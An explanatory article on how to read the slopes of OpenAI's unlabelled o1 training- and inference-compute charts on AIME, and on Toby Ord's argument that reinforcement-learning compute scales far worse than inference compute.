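# What the slopes of OpenAI's o1 compute charts can and cannot show

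## What do OpenAI's two o1 charts show, and what do they leave out?

OpenAI o1 is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. It was the first one OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced it on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which includes two scatter plots of the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam for American high-school students. One plots accuracy against the computation used to train the model, and the other against the computation the model used while answering. Neither compute axis has numbers.

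Researchers have since drawn some large conclusions from the steepness of the two rows of dots about how much further each route can improve AI, and at what price. How well those conclusions hold up depends on exactly what OpenAI plotted, which the company only partly disclosed.

### Training and thinking

Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of human writing. Reasoning models such as o1 then go through reinforcement learning (RL). In *How far can reasoning models scale?*, the research group Epoch AI describes this stage as the model trying difficult problems and receiving feedback on its solutions. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of text that earned good feedback. The computation used in this stage is RL compute, as distinct from pre-training compute.

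In mathematics and programming, a computer can supply the feedback by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that problems with checkable answers probably made up a large share of the training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has described a set-up of this kind in detail. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains that DeepSeek's R1-Zero model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its thinking between the right markers. No neural network graded the intermediate steps.

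A chain of thought is the text that o1 writes on the way to an answer. It is made up of reasoning tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token takes computation to produce, so a longer chain of thought means more inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. On this same exam, the evaluation company Vals AI, in *AIME* (2026), records about 11,000 tokens per test for o1 and about 1,300 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time.

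### The exam and the published scores

The exam is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), open only to students who did very well in an earlier contest. There are two papers a year, each with 15 questions of rising difficulty. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes automatic marking easy. According to Vals AI, the median entrant has historically got four to six questions right.

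The charts measure accuracy as pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right with a single attempt. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so careful evaluators average over several. Vals AI, for example, ran every model eight times on each year's questions. Averaging matters on an exam this short because, if a model attempts each of a year's thirty questions only once, one lucky answer raises its score by 3.3 percentage points.

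In an appendix to the announcement, OpenAI gave these scores for the 2024 papers:

| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Majority vote over 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |

The o1-preview column shows scores for the early version that OpenAI released to users that day. For GPT-4o, the main text of the announcement gives 12%, or 1.8 questions out of 15, while the table gives 9.3%. OpenAI does not explain the difference. It is less than half a question per exam, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between these scores. The main text also reports a higher score for o1, 93%, which OpenAI got by generating 1,000 answers to each question and ranking them with a learned scoring function.

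Unless it specified otherwise, OpenAI ran o1 on the "maximal test-time compute setting". So o1's test-time compute was adjustable in some way, and 74.4% is its single-attempt score at the highest setting.

### Equal gains at multiplied cost

Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis. A step of fixed width to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed factor, where on an ordinary axis it would add a fixed amount. A tenfold step is a decade, or order of magnitude. If the dots lie on a straight line, then

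accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

where *b* is the slope, in percentage points of accuracy per decade, and *a* sets the height of the line.

Suppose the slope is 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the model scores 30% with 1 unit. It will score 50% with 10 units and 70% with 100, so the first 20-point gain takes 9 extra units and the second takes 90. Anywhere on the line, each additional point of accuracy takes about 12% more total compute. If the slope were 40 points instead, the model would reach 70% with 10 units instead of 100.

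### The two panels

Both charts show o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis is "train-time compute" in the left-hand panel, the training chart, and "test-time compute" in the right-hand panel, the inference chart. In both, the dots rise from left to right in a nearly straight line. OpenAI adds only, in the caption, that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute.

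In its announcement, OpenAI equates train-time compute with the amount of reinforcement learning and test-time compute with "time spent thinking", and says that o1 improves as either one increases. This wording implies that the training axis measures RL compute and leaves out pre-training. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, an OpenAI paper from February 2025, reprints both charts and refers to RL compute and test-time inference compute. This supports the same reading, although the paper only labels these quantities and doesn't define them.

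The most cited reading of the dots' heights comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord estimates that accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% on the training chart and from about 20% to 80% on the inference chart. Ord takes each line to be the middle part of a longer S-shaped curve. Each line must eventually bend, since accuracy cannot pass 100%.

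### What OpenAI did not state

Hanada, who redrew both charts by reading the dots off OpenAI's image, notes that OpenAI gives no numerical values for the compute. The gaps go well beyond the missing numbers. The announcement leaves out:

- the unit of compute on either axis, which could be arithmetic operations, chip-hours, training steps or tokens;
- the absolute amount of compute at any dot. When Epoch AI tried to work out the scale of o1's RL training in 2025, it had to reason from other companies' models, and it added that it did not know how OpenAI measures this compute in the first place;
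- how OpenAI made the model think for longer or shorter on the inference chart;
- how much thinking time the model had at each dot of the training chart;
- the number of attempts per question behind each dot;
- whether the dots on the training chart are checkpoints, meaning saved copies of one model partway through a single training run, or the results of separate runs;
- which years' AIME papers the charts use. The scores in the text are for 2024, but the charts mention only "AIME".

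How OpenAI varied o1's thinking time has attracted the most guesswork. In September 2024 the newsletter Interconnects suggested, in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, that o1 wrote several candidates for each step of its reasoning and rated them, and that OpenAI could change the number of candidates. By December the newsletter argued that o1 did no such search. It suggested instead that a prompt might tell the model how long it could write, or that OpenAI might not have controlled the length at all. In that case, OpenAI would have collected many answers to each question, grouped them by length and scored each group.

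All of these methods could produce a rising row of dots, but the dots would mean different things. Sorting answers by length shows how accuracy varies with the length the model chose, not what would happen if someone made it think ten times longer about the same question. Another possibility is cutting the model off early, and *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out how easily that yields a scaling curve. Such a curve shows how much accuracy a model loses by stopping early, which may differ from what it would gain by thinking past its usual length.

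The published scores also do not let an outsider place the finished o1 on either chart with any confidence without knowing the settings used. On Ord's reading, the training chart ends at about 66%, some eight points below the 74.4% that o1 scored at its maximal setting. The training dots may come from shorter thinking, the last of them may not be the finished o1, or the charts may use a different set of exam papers. The inference chart ends above o1's score, at about 80%, though the real gap may be much smaller because that figure is approximate.

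### Reception, and the interest in the slopes

Interconnects predicted that the two charts would become "a landmark figure in the history of AI" and took them as confirming that inference has its own scaling laws. ARC Prize, which runs a competition built on abstract puzzles, published *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) the day after the launch and thought the inference chart was the bigger news. It argued that a single benchmark score no longer means much if the score depends on how much compute the model may use, and that comparisons between systems have to take efficiency into account, though OpenAI had shared no efficiency figures.

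ARC Prize also noticed that the pattern was not unique to o1. Ryan Greenblatt, a competitor in its contest, had GPT-4o write up to 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checked them against the worked examples. Accuracy again rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs.

Ord expanded on this point in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). On a logarithmic compute axis, a straight line means that compute must grow exponentially to keep the gains constant, even though the line looks like healthy progress. The same is true of brute force, where a system simply tries over and over again. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force, but thought the charts alone give little evidence of it.

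The charts are long out of date as a measure of what AI can do today. Vals AI has stopped running AIME on new models because scores have clustered near the top. Its table of 16 April 2026 ranks Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 98.13% on the 2024 and 2025 exams combined, and o1 53rd, with 71.46%. People still use the charts as evidence about scaling. Leading developers mostly keep their training curves confidential, but OpenAI published a curve for RL compute alongside one for inference compute, using the same model family and exam.

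A developer pays for RL compute once, when it trains the model, but pays for inference compute every time someone asks a question. Which it should buy more of depends on how much accuracy each adds for the money. Hanada illustrates the trade-off with earlier research on board games, where using ten times more compute in training improved play by the same amount as using fifteen times more during the game. A developer that had spent £1 million on training and £1 on inference would do better to raise its inference spending to £15 than its training spending to £10 million. With millions of games to play, extra training could easily be cheaper.

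The o1 charts seem to give an exchange rate of this kind for reasoning models. The rate is the slope ratio, *r*, which is the slope of the inference chart divided by the slope of the training chart. If *r* is 1, a tenfold increase in either kind of compute gives the same gain. Ord, helped by a later version of the charts with relative numbers on the compute axes, concludes that *r* is about 2, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference for the same improvement.

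## How can a slope be read from an axis that has no numbers?

The slope of a row of dots is the rise in accuracy between two of them, in percentage points, divided by the number of decades (factors of ten) of compute between them. The accuracy axis has numbers, so it gives the rise directly. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes but left small tick marks, and their spacing is enough to count the decades.

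### Counting decades

On a logarithmic axis, a plotting program places each value at a distance proportional to its logarithm. The base-10 logarithm of 1 is 0, that of 2 is 0.301, that of 3 is 0.477 and that of 10 is 1. If a decade is 100 mm wide on the page, the tick for 2 stands 30.1 mm to the right of the tick for 1, and the tick for 3 stands another 17.6 mm along. The gaps keep shrinking until the decade ends:

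| Ticks | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, as a share of a decade | 0.301 | 0.176 | 0.125 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.046 |

The next ticks mark 20, 30, 40 and so on. Going from 10 to 20 is a doubling, just like going from 1 to 2, so that gap is 0.301 again and the whole sequence repeats. Each repeat is one decade. A reader can also work with part of a sequence, because the ratio between neighbouring gaps changes along it. For example, the gap from 2 to 3 is 1.41 times as wide as the next gap, while the gap from 5 to 6 is only 1.18 times as wide as the next.

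OpenAI's original charts seem to lack the major ticks, which normally mark the powers of ten on such an axis. Ord later reproduced a copy of the charts "with labels (and major tick marks) included", which implies that the originals have only minor ticks. Without the major ticks, the widest gap runs from 9 to 20 and takes up 0.347 of a decade. It still occurs once per decade, so the count is the same.

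The ticks are unevenly spaced because the axis is logarithmic, though some readers have wondered whether OpenAI was trying to make the line look steeper. A logarithmic axis does change the picture a great deal. On an ordinary axis from 1 to 100, the stretch from 1 to 10 would fill only 9% of the width but contain half of the total gain, so the dots would rise steeply and then flatten out.

Another easy mistake is to read every tick as a factor of ten, which would make a panel that covers two orders of magnitude seem to cover more than a dozen. Stretching a chart sideways makes the line look flatter, but it spreads the ticks by the same proportion, so the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute stays the same.

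A more formal account of chart reading helps to explain why the ticks are enough. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, describe how software can turn a published chart back into data. A plotting program positions every value using two numbers, a scale and an offset:

position = scale × log₁₀(value) + offset

The ticks follow the same formula. Normally a reader recovers the scale and the offset by comparing the ticks' positions with their printed labels. If the labels are missing, the repeating pattern of ticks still gives the scale, which is the distance on the page that represents a tenfold increase in compute. The pattern does not give the offset, so nobody can tell whether a dot stands for a thousand units of compute or a billion, but calculating a slope requires only the scale.

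### The slope ratio

Suppose accuracy rises by *s* percentage points between the first dot and the last, and *D* decades separate them. Then

slope = *s* / *D*

and the slope ratio is

*r* = (*s*_inference / *s*_training) × (*D*_training / *D*_inference)

Ord counts "almost exactly" two decades on each axis. The inference chart climbs from 20% to 80%, or 30 points per decade, and the training chart climbs from 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per decade. Dividing 30 by 16.5 gives an *r* of about 1.8. Ord describes the training slope as "almost exactly half" of the inference slope, although it is 55% by these rounded readings.

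Since both panels cover the same number of decades, that number cancels out and *r* is 60 divided by 33, or about 1.8. Reading every tick as a factor of ten would make both slopes badly wrong but leave their ratio right. The base of the logarithm also cancels. Per doubling of compute, the slopes are about 9 and 5 points, and their ratio is still 1.8.

Sun and Xiao estimate that digitising a chart by hand gives two or three significant figures. Their software does better when a chart is stored as vector graphics, a format that keeps the coordinates of every marker. They used it to recover the data behind a chart of the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result about pre-training compute, and reproduced a published correction to its confidence interval. Published charts can therefore provide real information about scaling, but when the dots are read off an ordinary image, it is reasonable to quote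 *r* as 1.8, not 1.82.

AI models have trouble with logarithmic axes too. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models to read values from figures in biology preprints. The best model came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions, but within 2% on only 73.8%. The researchers inspected a sample of the errors and found that they often came from reading between the ticks of a logarithmic axis. In one case a model predicted 300 when the true value was about 253, an error of 19%, though the two positions look close together on the page.

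Slopes are much less sensitive to this kind of error. The values 253 and 300 are only 0.075 of a decade apart, and misplacing the last dot by that much on a two-decade span would change the slope by about 4%. Reading the dots' heights takes at least as much care, because an error of one percentage point in the training chart's rise changes *r* by about 3%.

### Miscounting a decade

Miscounting the decades in one panel would cause a far larger error. The table uses Ord's accuracy readings and changes only the number of decades.

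| Decades, training | Decades, inference | Training slope | Inference slope | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16.5 | 30 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 16.5 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 20 | 1.8 |

These differences are larger than they look, because *r* is measured in orders of magnitude. A gain that takes a tenfold increase in inference compute takes *r* factors of ten in RL compute. That is about 66 times more RL compute with an *r* of 1.8, more than 500 times with 2.7, and only about 16 times with 1.2.

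A subtler version of the same error is to measure the change in accuracy from the first dot to the last but count the decades across the whole panel. Ord's two decades are the length of the axis. If the training dots covered only 1.8 decades, while the inference dots covered the full two, the training slope would be 18.3 points per decade and *r* would be 1.6.

### The copy with relative numbers

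In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay dated 20 October 2025, Ord inferred from the original charts that each compute axis covers two decades (a hundredfold increase), "despite the numbers being removed from the x-axis". The November version, a paper with a slightly longer title, adds a copy of the same two charts with relative numbers on the compute axes. Ord says this copy confirms the hundredfold range.

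The two versions differ in small ways that reflect the new evidence. In his October essay, Ord wrote that a climb from 20% to 80% with 100 times more compute was "almost certainly" what was happening on the inference chart. The November paper omits "almost certainly". The essay also said OpenAI had removed "all numbers" from the charts, while the paper says "all absolute numbers".

The source of the copy is less clear. Ord credits it to "OpenAI (2025)", but the paper's reference list has no entry under that name. It lists a 2025a, the announcement of OpenAI's later models o3 and o4-mini, and a 2025b, the announcement of GPT-5. OpenAI's February 2025 paper on competitive programming reprints both o1 charts and would fit the date, but Ord doesn't name it, so the match is a guess. The source doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it would matter to anyone looking for a definition of the axes in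 the text around the charts.

Relative numbers express compute as a multiple of some baseline. They show how many powers of ten each axis covers, but not what the baseline is. The two panels may also have different baselines, so the compute at 10 on the training axis could differ from the compute at 10 on the inference axis by a factor of many millions.

### Changes of unit

Even the copy with numbers leaves open what OpenAI counted. Whether this matters for the slope depends on how one measure converts into another. Take a straight line with slope *b*, and let *C* be compute in some unit:

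accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*C*)

**Multiplying by a constant.** Let the new measure be *C*′ = *kC*. Then log₁₀(*C*) = log₁₀(*C*′) − log₁₀(*k*), and the line becomes

accuracy = (*a* − *b* log₁₀ *k*) + *b* × log₁₀(*C*′)

Changing the unit of compute changes the height of the line but not its slope, *b*. For example, converting chip-seconds to chip-hours divides every value by 3,600, which moves all the dots about 3.6 decades to the left without tilting the row. Converting tokens to arithmetic operations also leaves the slope unchanged, as long as every token takes the same number of operations. The constant can differ between panels, so *r* is unaffected even if OpenAI measured training in chip-hours and inference in tokens.

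The same algebra proves that no one can recover absolute compute from the original charts. If every value on an unlabelled axis were multiplied by a million, the dots and ticks would stay where they were, so two models whose training compute differed a millionfold could produce identical charts. This limits the usefulness of *r* too, because a developer choosing between the two kinds of compute also needs to know how much of each it already uses.

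Constant factors also cannot explain why one line is shallower than another. Ord suggested that the poor scaling of RL fits with how little information it provides, less than a ten-thousandth as much per arithmetic operation as pre-training. A fixed ten-thousandfold disadvantage would move the line four powers of ten to the right without changing its slope. To make the line shallower, the disadvantage would have to grow during training. Ord has since accepted that the explanation doesn't fully fit for this reason, though a disadvantage that grows with the length of the model's answers might account for part of the effect.

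**Raising to a power.** Now let *C*′ = *C*^*p*. Then log₁₀(*C*′) = *p* × log₁₀(*C*), so

accuracy = *a* + (*b*/*p*) × log₁₀(*C*′)

and the slope is divided by *p*. In the essay for Forethought, Ord gives an example from game-playing programs. A technique called alpha-beta pruning lets a program search far fewer moves than a plain search would. Costs still rise exponentially, but the exponent is halved, so the program pays roughly the square root of the original cost. That makes *p* one half and doubles the slope. Ord considers this a more valuable kind of progress than a constant saving, which only shifts the curve to the left.

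Whether the axis measures compute or training steps could matter for a training chart. Suppose that a model's answers grow longer in proportion to the number of training steps it has completed. Each step then uses more compute than the one before, and total compute grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. A line that gains 16.5 points per decade of compute would gain 33 points per decade of steps. Replacing compute with steps on the training axis alone would lower *r* from 1.8 to 0.9, and RL would look like the slightly better route. The change would not be visible in the tick marks, because they follow the same pattern whatever the axis measures.

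**Adding a constant.** Finally, let *C*′ = *C* + *F*, where *F* is a fixed amount, such as the compute that went into pre-training. The line is no longer straight. Its slope at any point is

*b* × (*C* + *F*) / *C*

which is very steep while *C* is small compared with *F*, and approaches *b* once *C* is much larger.

If a training run's RL compute grows from 1 unit to 100, on top of 100 units of pre-training, total compute grows from 101 to 200, which is only 0.3 of a decade. The same 33-point rise then gives an average slope of about 111 points per decade, and *r* drops to about 0.3. The dots would also form an obvious curve, because the first half of the gain would come over 0.04 of a decade and the second half over 0.26.

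In OpenAI's training chart, by contrast, the dots form a nearly straight row across two decades of compute, a hundredfold increase. For a total that includes a fixed amount to grow that much, the part that varies must end up at least 99 times as large as the fixed part. Ord guesses that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, so a total that included pre-training could hardly have grown a hundredfold. Epoch AI likewise thinks that a similar chart for o3 probably leaves pre-training out.

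## How did Toby Ord conclude that training needs 10,000 times more compute where inference needs 100?

Ord set out the argument in the October 2025 essay and kept its main steps and numbers in the November paper. Ord got the figure of 10,000 by extending the line on the training chart until it covered the same range of accuracy as the line on the inference chart. Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one generation of GPT models. That larger figure also depends on studies of different systems, including a program that plays a board game.

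### From two slopes to 10,000

Only some of the steps come straight from the charts:

1. Both charts have the same accuracy axis, so a point gained on one is worth a point gained on the other. (Read from the charts, assuming that both use the same exam papers.)
2. Each compute axis covers two decades. (Read from the tick marks.)
3. The dots on each chart lie on a roughly straight line, so one slope describes each chart. (Read from the charts.)
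4. The training slope is about half the inference slope. (Calculated from Ord's accuracy readings, then rounded down from 55%.)
5. Any given gain takes twice as many decades of RL compute as of inference compute. (Assumes that both lines stay straight.)
6. The climb from 20% to 80% takes two decades of inference compute, so it would take four decades of RL compute, a factor of 10,000. (Extrapolated.)

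The training dots run only from about 33% to 66%. At 16.5 points per decade, extending the line to 20% and 80% adds about 0.8 of a decade at each end. The total is 3.6 decades, or about 4,300 times the compute, which Ord rounds to 10,000 by treating the training slope as exactly half the inference slope. The rounded figure may not be too high, because if the line is the middle of an S-curve, as Ord presumes, the curve flattens towards both ends and the full climb needs more compute than a straight line suggests. Ord also checks the figure against OpenAI's later chart of o3's training, which covers four decades.

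The same ratio gives a rule for increases of any size. If *r* is 2, multiplying RL compute by some factor is worth multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor. Ord states two cases:

- 10 times more RL compute gives the same boost as about 3 times more inference compute;
- 10,000 times more RL compute gives the same boost as 100 times more inference compute.

The first rule stays within the range of both charts, and rounding hardly affects it. With Ord's unrounded readings, 10 times more RL compute is worth about 3.5 times more inference compute. The second rule is more sensitive to rounding because the same small difference compounds over four factors of ten. With the unrounded readings, 10,000 times more RL compute would be worth about 160 times more inference compute, not 100.

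### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

OpenAI used roughly 100 times more pre-training compute for each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Ord asks how much RL compute would bring a similar improvement. He cannot work this out from the o1 charts alone, because neither shows the effect of pre-training. He therefore uses two earlier studies, and takes both to estimate that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance as much as 100 times more training compute.

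That means 1,000 times as much inference compute does the same job as 100 times as much pre-training compute. Each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth a 100-fold increase in RL compute, so matching the 1,000-fold increase takes 1,000,000 times as much RL compute. RL compute therefore has to grow by the cube of the factor pre-training would need. Ord calls the result an educated guess.

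In the first study, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. The networks learned with AlphaZero, a method in which a program starts from random play and improves by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training, had them play each other, and varied the size of the search tree from 1 position to 512.

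On the largest board, nine cells by nine, ten times more training could be traded for fifteen times more inference, the same rate as in Hanada's example. Applying that rate twice gives 225 times more inference for 100 times more training, well short of 1,000. The experiment also didn't cover a thousandfold increase in inference, since its largest search tree was 512 times the size of the smallest.

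A more basic problem is that Jones's networks had no pre-training on human games. They learned by self-play, which is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), so the study compares RL directly with inference. RL comes out slightly ahead, with an *r* of about 0.85. This doesn't refute Ord's figure of 2, because a network learning Hex from nothing has little in common with a language model already trained on much of the internet. But a study without pre-training is weak support for a conversion between inference and pre-training.

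The second study, a 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, compared several ways of trading training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates, which differ widely between techniques. A developer can train a smaller model on more data, which takes up to 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute and saves 0.7 of an order of magnitude of inference compute. At the other extreme, a model can make a huge number of attempts at a problem when the attempts are easy to check, and six orders of magnitude more inference compute then makes up for three orders of magnitude less training compute.

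Villalobos and Atkinson wrote that they "can't give precise numbers" for the general case. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute by increasing the other by somewhat more than one order of magnitude. They gave no estimate for chain of thought, the technique o1 relies on.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) does use recent language models. It groups them by training compute and estimates how many tokens the best in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One group needed about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The paper describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.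 The difference in inference compute is probably even less, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token.

The table applies each of these rates to a hundredfold increase in training compute. The last column squares the inference figure because Ord's ratio is 2.

| Source of the rate | Inference compute to match 100 times more training | RL compute to match it |
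|---|---|---|
| Ord's reading of the two studies | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Jones, Hex | 225 times | about 50,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions (in tokens) | about 200 times | about 40,000 times |
| 2023 report, smaller model with more data | about 15 times | about 200 times |
| 2023 report, tree search | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 2023 report, many attempts with expensive checks | about 800 times | about 600,000 times |
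| 2023 report, many attempts with cheap checks | 10,000 times | 100,000,000 times |

Most of these rows go beyond the evidence. In the 2023 report, only repeated attempts with checks that take little compute cover a full factor of 100 in training compute. Even so, the spread is far too wide to support a general conversion. A figure of one million is possible, but 10,000 is equally defensible.

Ord does not seem firmly committed to the exact number either. In one reply to readers, he wrote that total training compute would have to increase 100,000 times. One of those readers guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, instead of three times as many, which would lower the figure to between 1,000 and 10,000.

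### Why RL had been cheap to scale

Reasoning models improved quickly in 2024 and 2025 despite these poor rates. Ord attributes this to developers starting with so little RL compute that they could multiply it many times without adding much to total training compute. The table shows how that total changes as RL compute grows from 1% of pre-training compute, with pre-training compute set to 1 unit.

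| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the latest tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's first rule, each tenfold increase in RL compute improves the model as much as letting it think about three times longer. The step from 0.01 to 0.1, which Ord uses to illustrate the move from o1 to o3, adds only 9% to the cost of training. Tripling the number of reasoning tokens would triple the cost of every answer, so the extra RL is much cheaper for a company with many users. Two steps later, going from 1 to 10 brings the same improvement but multiplies the cost of training by 5.5.

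Ord estimates that by November 2025 RL compute had already grown about a millionfold, while total training costs had at most doubled. By Ord's conversion, developers had gained roughly one GPT generation's worth of improvement for a tiny fraction of the usual cost. A second millionfold increase would be infeasible. Ord calculates that, starting from Grok 4, which the company xAI trained on 200,000 chips, it would take the equivalent of a million data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity.

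Ord's evidence that RL would soon stop being a small share of training compute comes from xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025. A chart in the video compares pre-training compute with RL compute, and Ord takes it to suggest that the two had become about equal. Like the original o1 charts, this chart has no numbers.

xAI's written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), supports the same conclusion but is no more exact. It describes RL training "at pretraining scale" and more than ten times the compute used previously. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* gives the figure as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, the previous model. "Pretraining scale" could mean that RL used as much compute as pre-training, or only that it ran on a cluster as large as the one xAI would use for pre-training.

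One reader of Ord's essay objected that a chart without numbers shows little except that xAI used more RL than last time. The same reader suspected that xAI was less efficient at RL than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which have worked on it for much longer. Another reader replied that the argument only requires RL and pre-training compute to be roughly equal, because the world does not have the chips, electricity or money to multiply either by another million.

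The reply is mostly right. A chart can show a ratio without showing amounts, provided xAI drew it to scale, which outsiders cannot check. The millionfold argument doesn't need the chart to be very accurate. If RL compute were only 1% of pre-training compute, multiplying it by a million would make it 10,000 times larger than pre-training. The chart's accuracy matters much more for the timing, since every tenfold error in the ratio shifts the point where scaling RL stops being a small addition to total training compute by one step in the table.

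The first reader answered that people had also expected AI developers to run out of training data years earlier, and that better methods had delayed the problem. Ord's rules do assume a fixed training method. xAI reported that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times more compute-efficient. If that means six times as much learning from the same compute, it is equivalent to increasing RL compute by nearly 0.8 of an order of magnitude without adding chips.

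### What Ord concludes

Ord concludes that most further gains from reasoning models will have to come from longer thinking, which users pay for with every answer. He also thinks longer inference gives a model more time without making it more intelligent, so developers may be losing their ability to turn compute into intelligence.

The November paper is slightly more cautious than the October essay. In the essay, Ord thought developers might manage one more tenfold increase in RL compute before cheap scaling ended, and wrote that they "may have lost" this ability. The paper allows for a tenfold or hundredfold increase and changes the phrase to "may be losing". Between the two versions, a reader questioned whether Ord was predicting that progress would slow within a few years. Ord replied that a slowdown was likely, but that the main claim was that growth in compute would contribute less to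 AI progress than before. Ord also agreed that the sentence about lost ability sounded stronger than intended.

Even with a ratio of 2, more RL can reduce the total compute a developer needs. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on RL and expects to use 1,000 on answering questions. By Ord's rule, it could use 10 units on RL and get the same accuracy with 316 units of inference, cutting the total from 1,001 to 326. With 100 units on RL, it would need only 100 for inference, for a total of 200. Increasing RL to 1,000 units would push the total back above 1,000.

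Epoch AI derives the general result that total compute is lowest when a developer divides it in proportion to the slopes. When *r* is 2, this means one unit of RL for every two of inference. In early 2026, Ord suggested a similar balance of perhaps 3:1:2 between pre-training, RL and inference.

Epoch AI agrees in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that spending on inference often seems more efficient when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer. But it doubts that the resulting costs will last, because the price of a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the upper end of that range, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI also finds the evidence on RL too thin for strong conclusions and advises taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt".

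Ord has since been more specific about the size and timing of the effect, writing in 2026 that the push from compute might halve and that progress would slow appreciably from 2027. He still uses the charts in the same way, and the copy of the paper that Oxford's research archive received in January 2026 still says that RL needs 10,000 times more compute where inference needs 100. In April 2026, The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), a discussion page from a group that organises public reviews of research, noted that nobody had yet published an independent quantitative audit of Ord's reasoning.

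## What does "compute" mean on each axis?

The tick marks show how many factors of ten each axis spans, but not what quantity OpenAI plotted. Ord's ratio compares RL compute with inference compute, so it is right only if one axis measures all of the RL compute and nothing else, and the other does the same for inference compute. There is good evidence that the training axis leaves out pre-training. It is much less clear whether that axis includes all of o1's reasoning training, or which unit OpenAI used for inference.

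### RL compute or all training compute

OpenAI's wording in both the o1 and o3 announcements points to RL. When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) described "retracing the scaling path", this time in RL, with another order of magnitude of training compute.

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI made a more independent argument based on a similar chart, shown in the o3 launch video, that plots the AIME scores of o1 and o3 against training compute. The presenters did not explain the compute axis. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about 10,000 times less compute than the finished o3, yet it scored around 25%.

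You considers such a score very unlikely if the axis shows total compute, because leading models struggled with AIME until late 2024. Even GPT-4o, which was fully pre-trained, scored only 9% to 12%. If each GPT generation uses 100 times more compute than the last, a factor of 10,000 separates GPT-2 from GPT-4. You adds that a total-compute axis would mean OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 from models whose pre-training was far from complete, which makes little sense.

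The argument also applies to the original o1 chart. That chart spans only a factor of 100 in compute, but its first dot is higher, at about 33%. If the axis showed total compute, a model with a hundredth of the final compute would have scored about three times as well as GPT-4o. The straight row of dots is also evidence against the axis including a large fixed amount of pre-training compute, as the algebra for adding a constant showed.

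If this reading were wrong, *r* would be higher. For example, if the axis showed total compute growing from 1 to 100, and pre-training made up 0.9 of the first unit, RL compute would grow from 0.1 to 99.1. That is three decades instead of two, so *r* would rise from 1.8 to 2.7.

Even with pre-training excluded, it is unclear what OpenAI counted as RL compute. Epoch AI does not know how the company measures it and says the term "reasoning compute" is itself ambiguous. For example, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning learned from written examples of good reasoning before going through RL. A developer could count that first stage or leave it out, and could also include compute used for experiments that never became part of the final model.

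Published estimates for DeepSeek's models show how far such counts can differ. Epoch AI puts the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 at about 20% of pre-training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero, based on GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). The two models are related but different, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in how much RL compute they used relative to pre-training.

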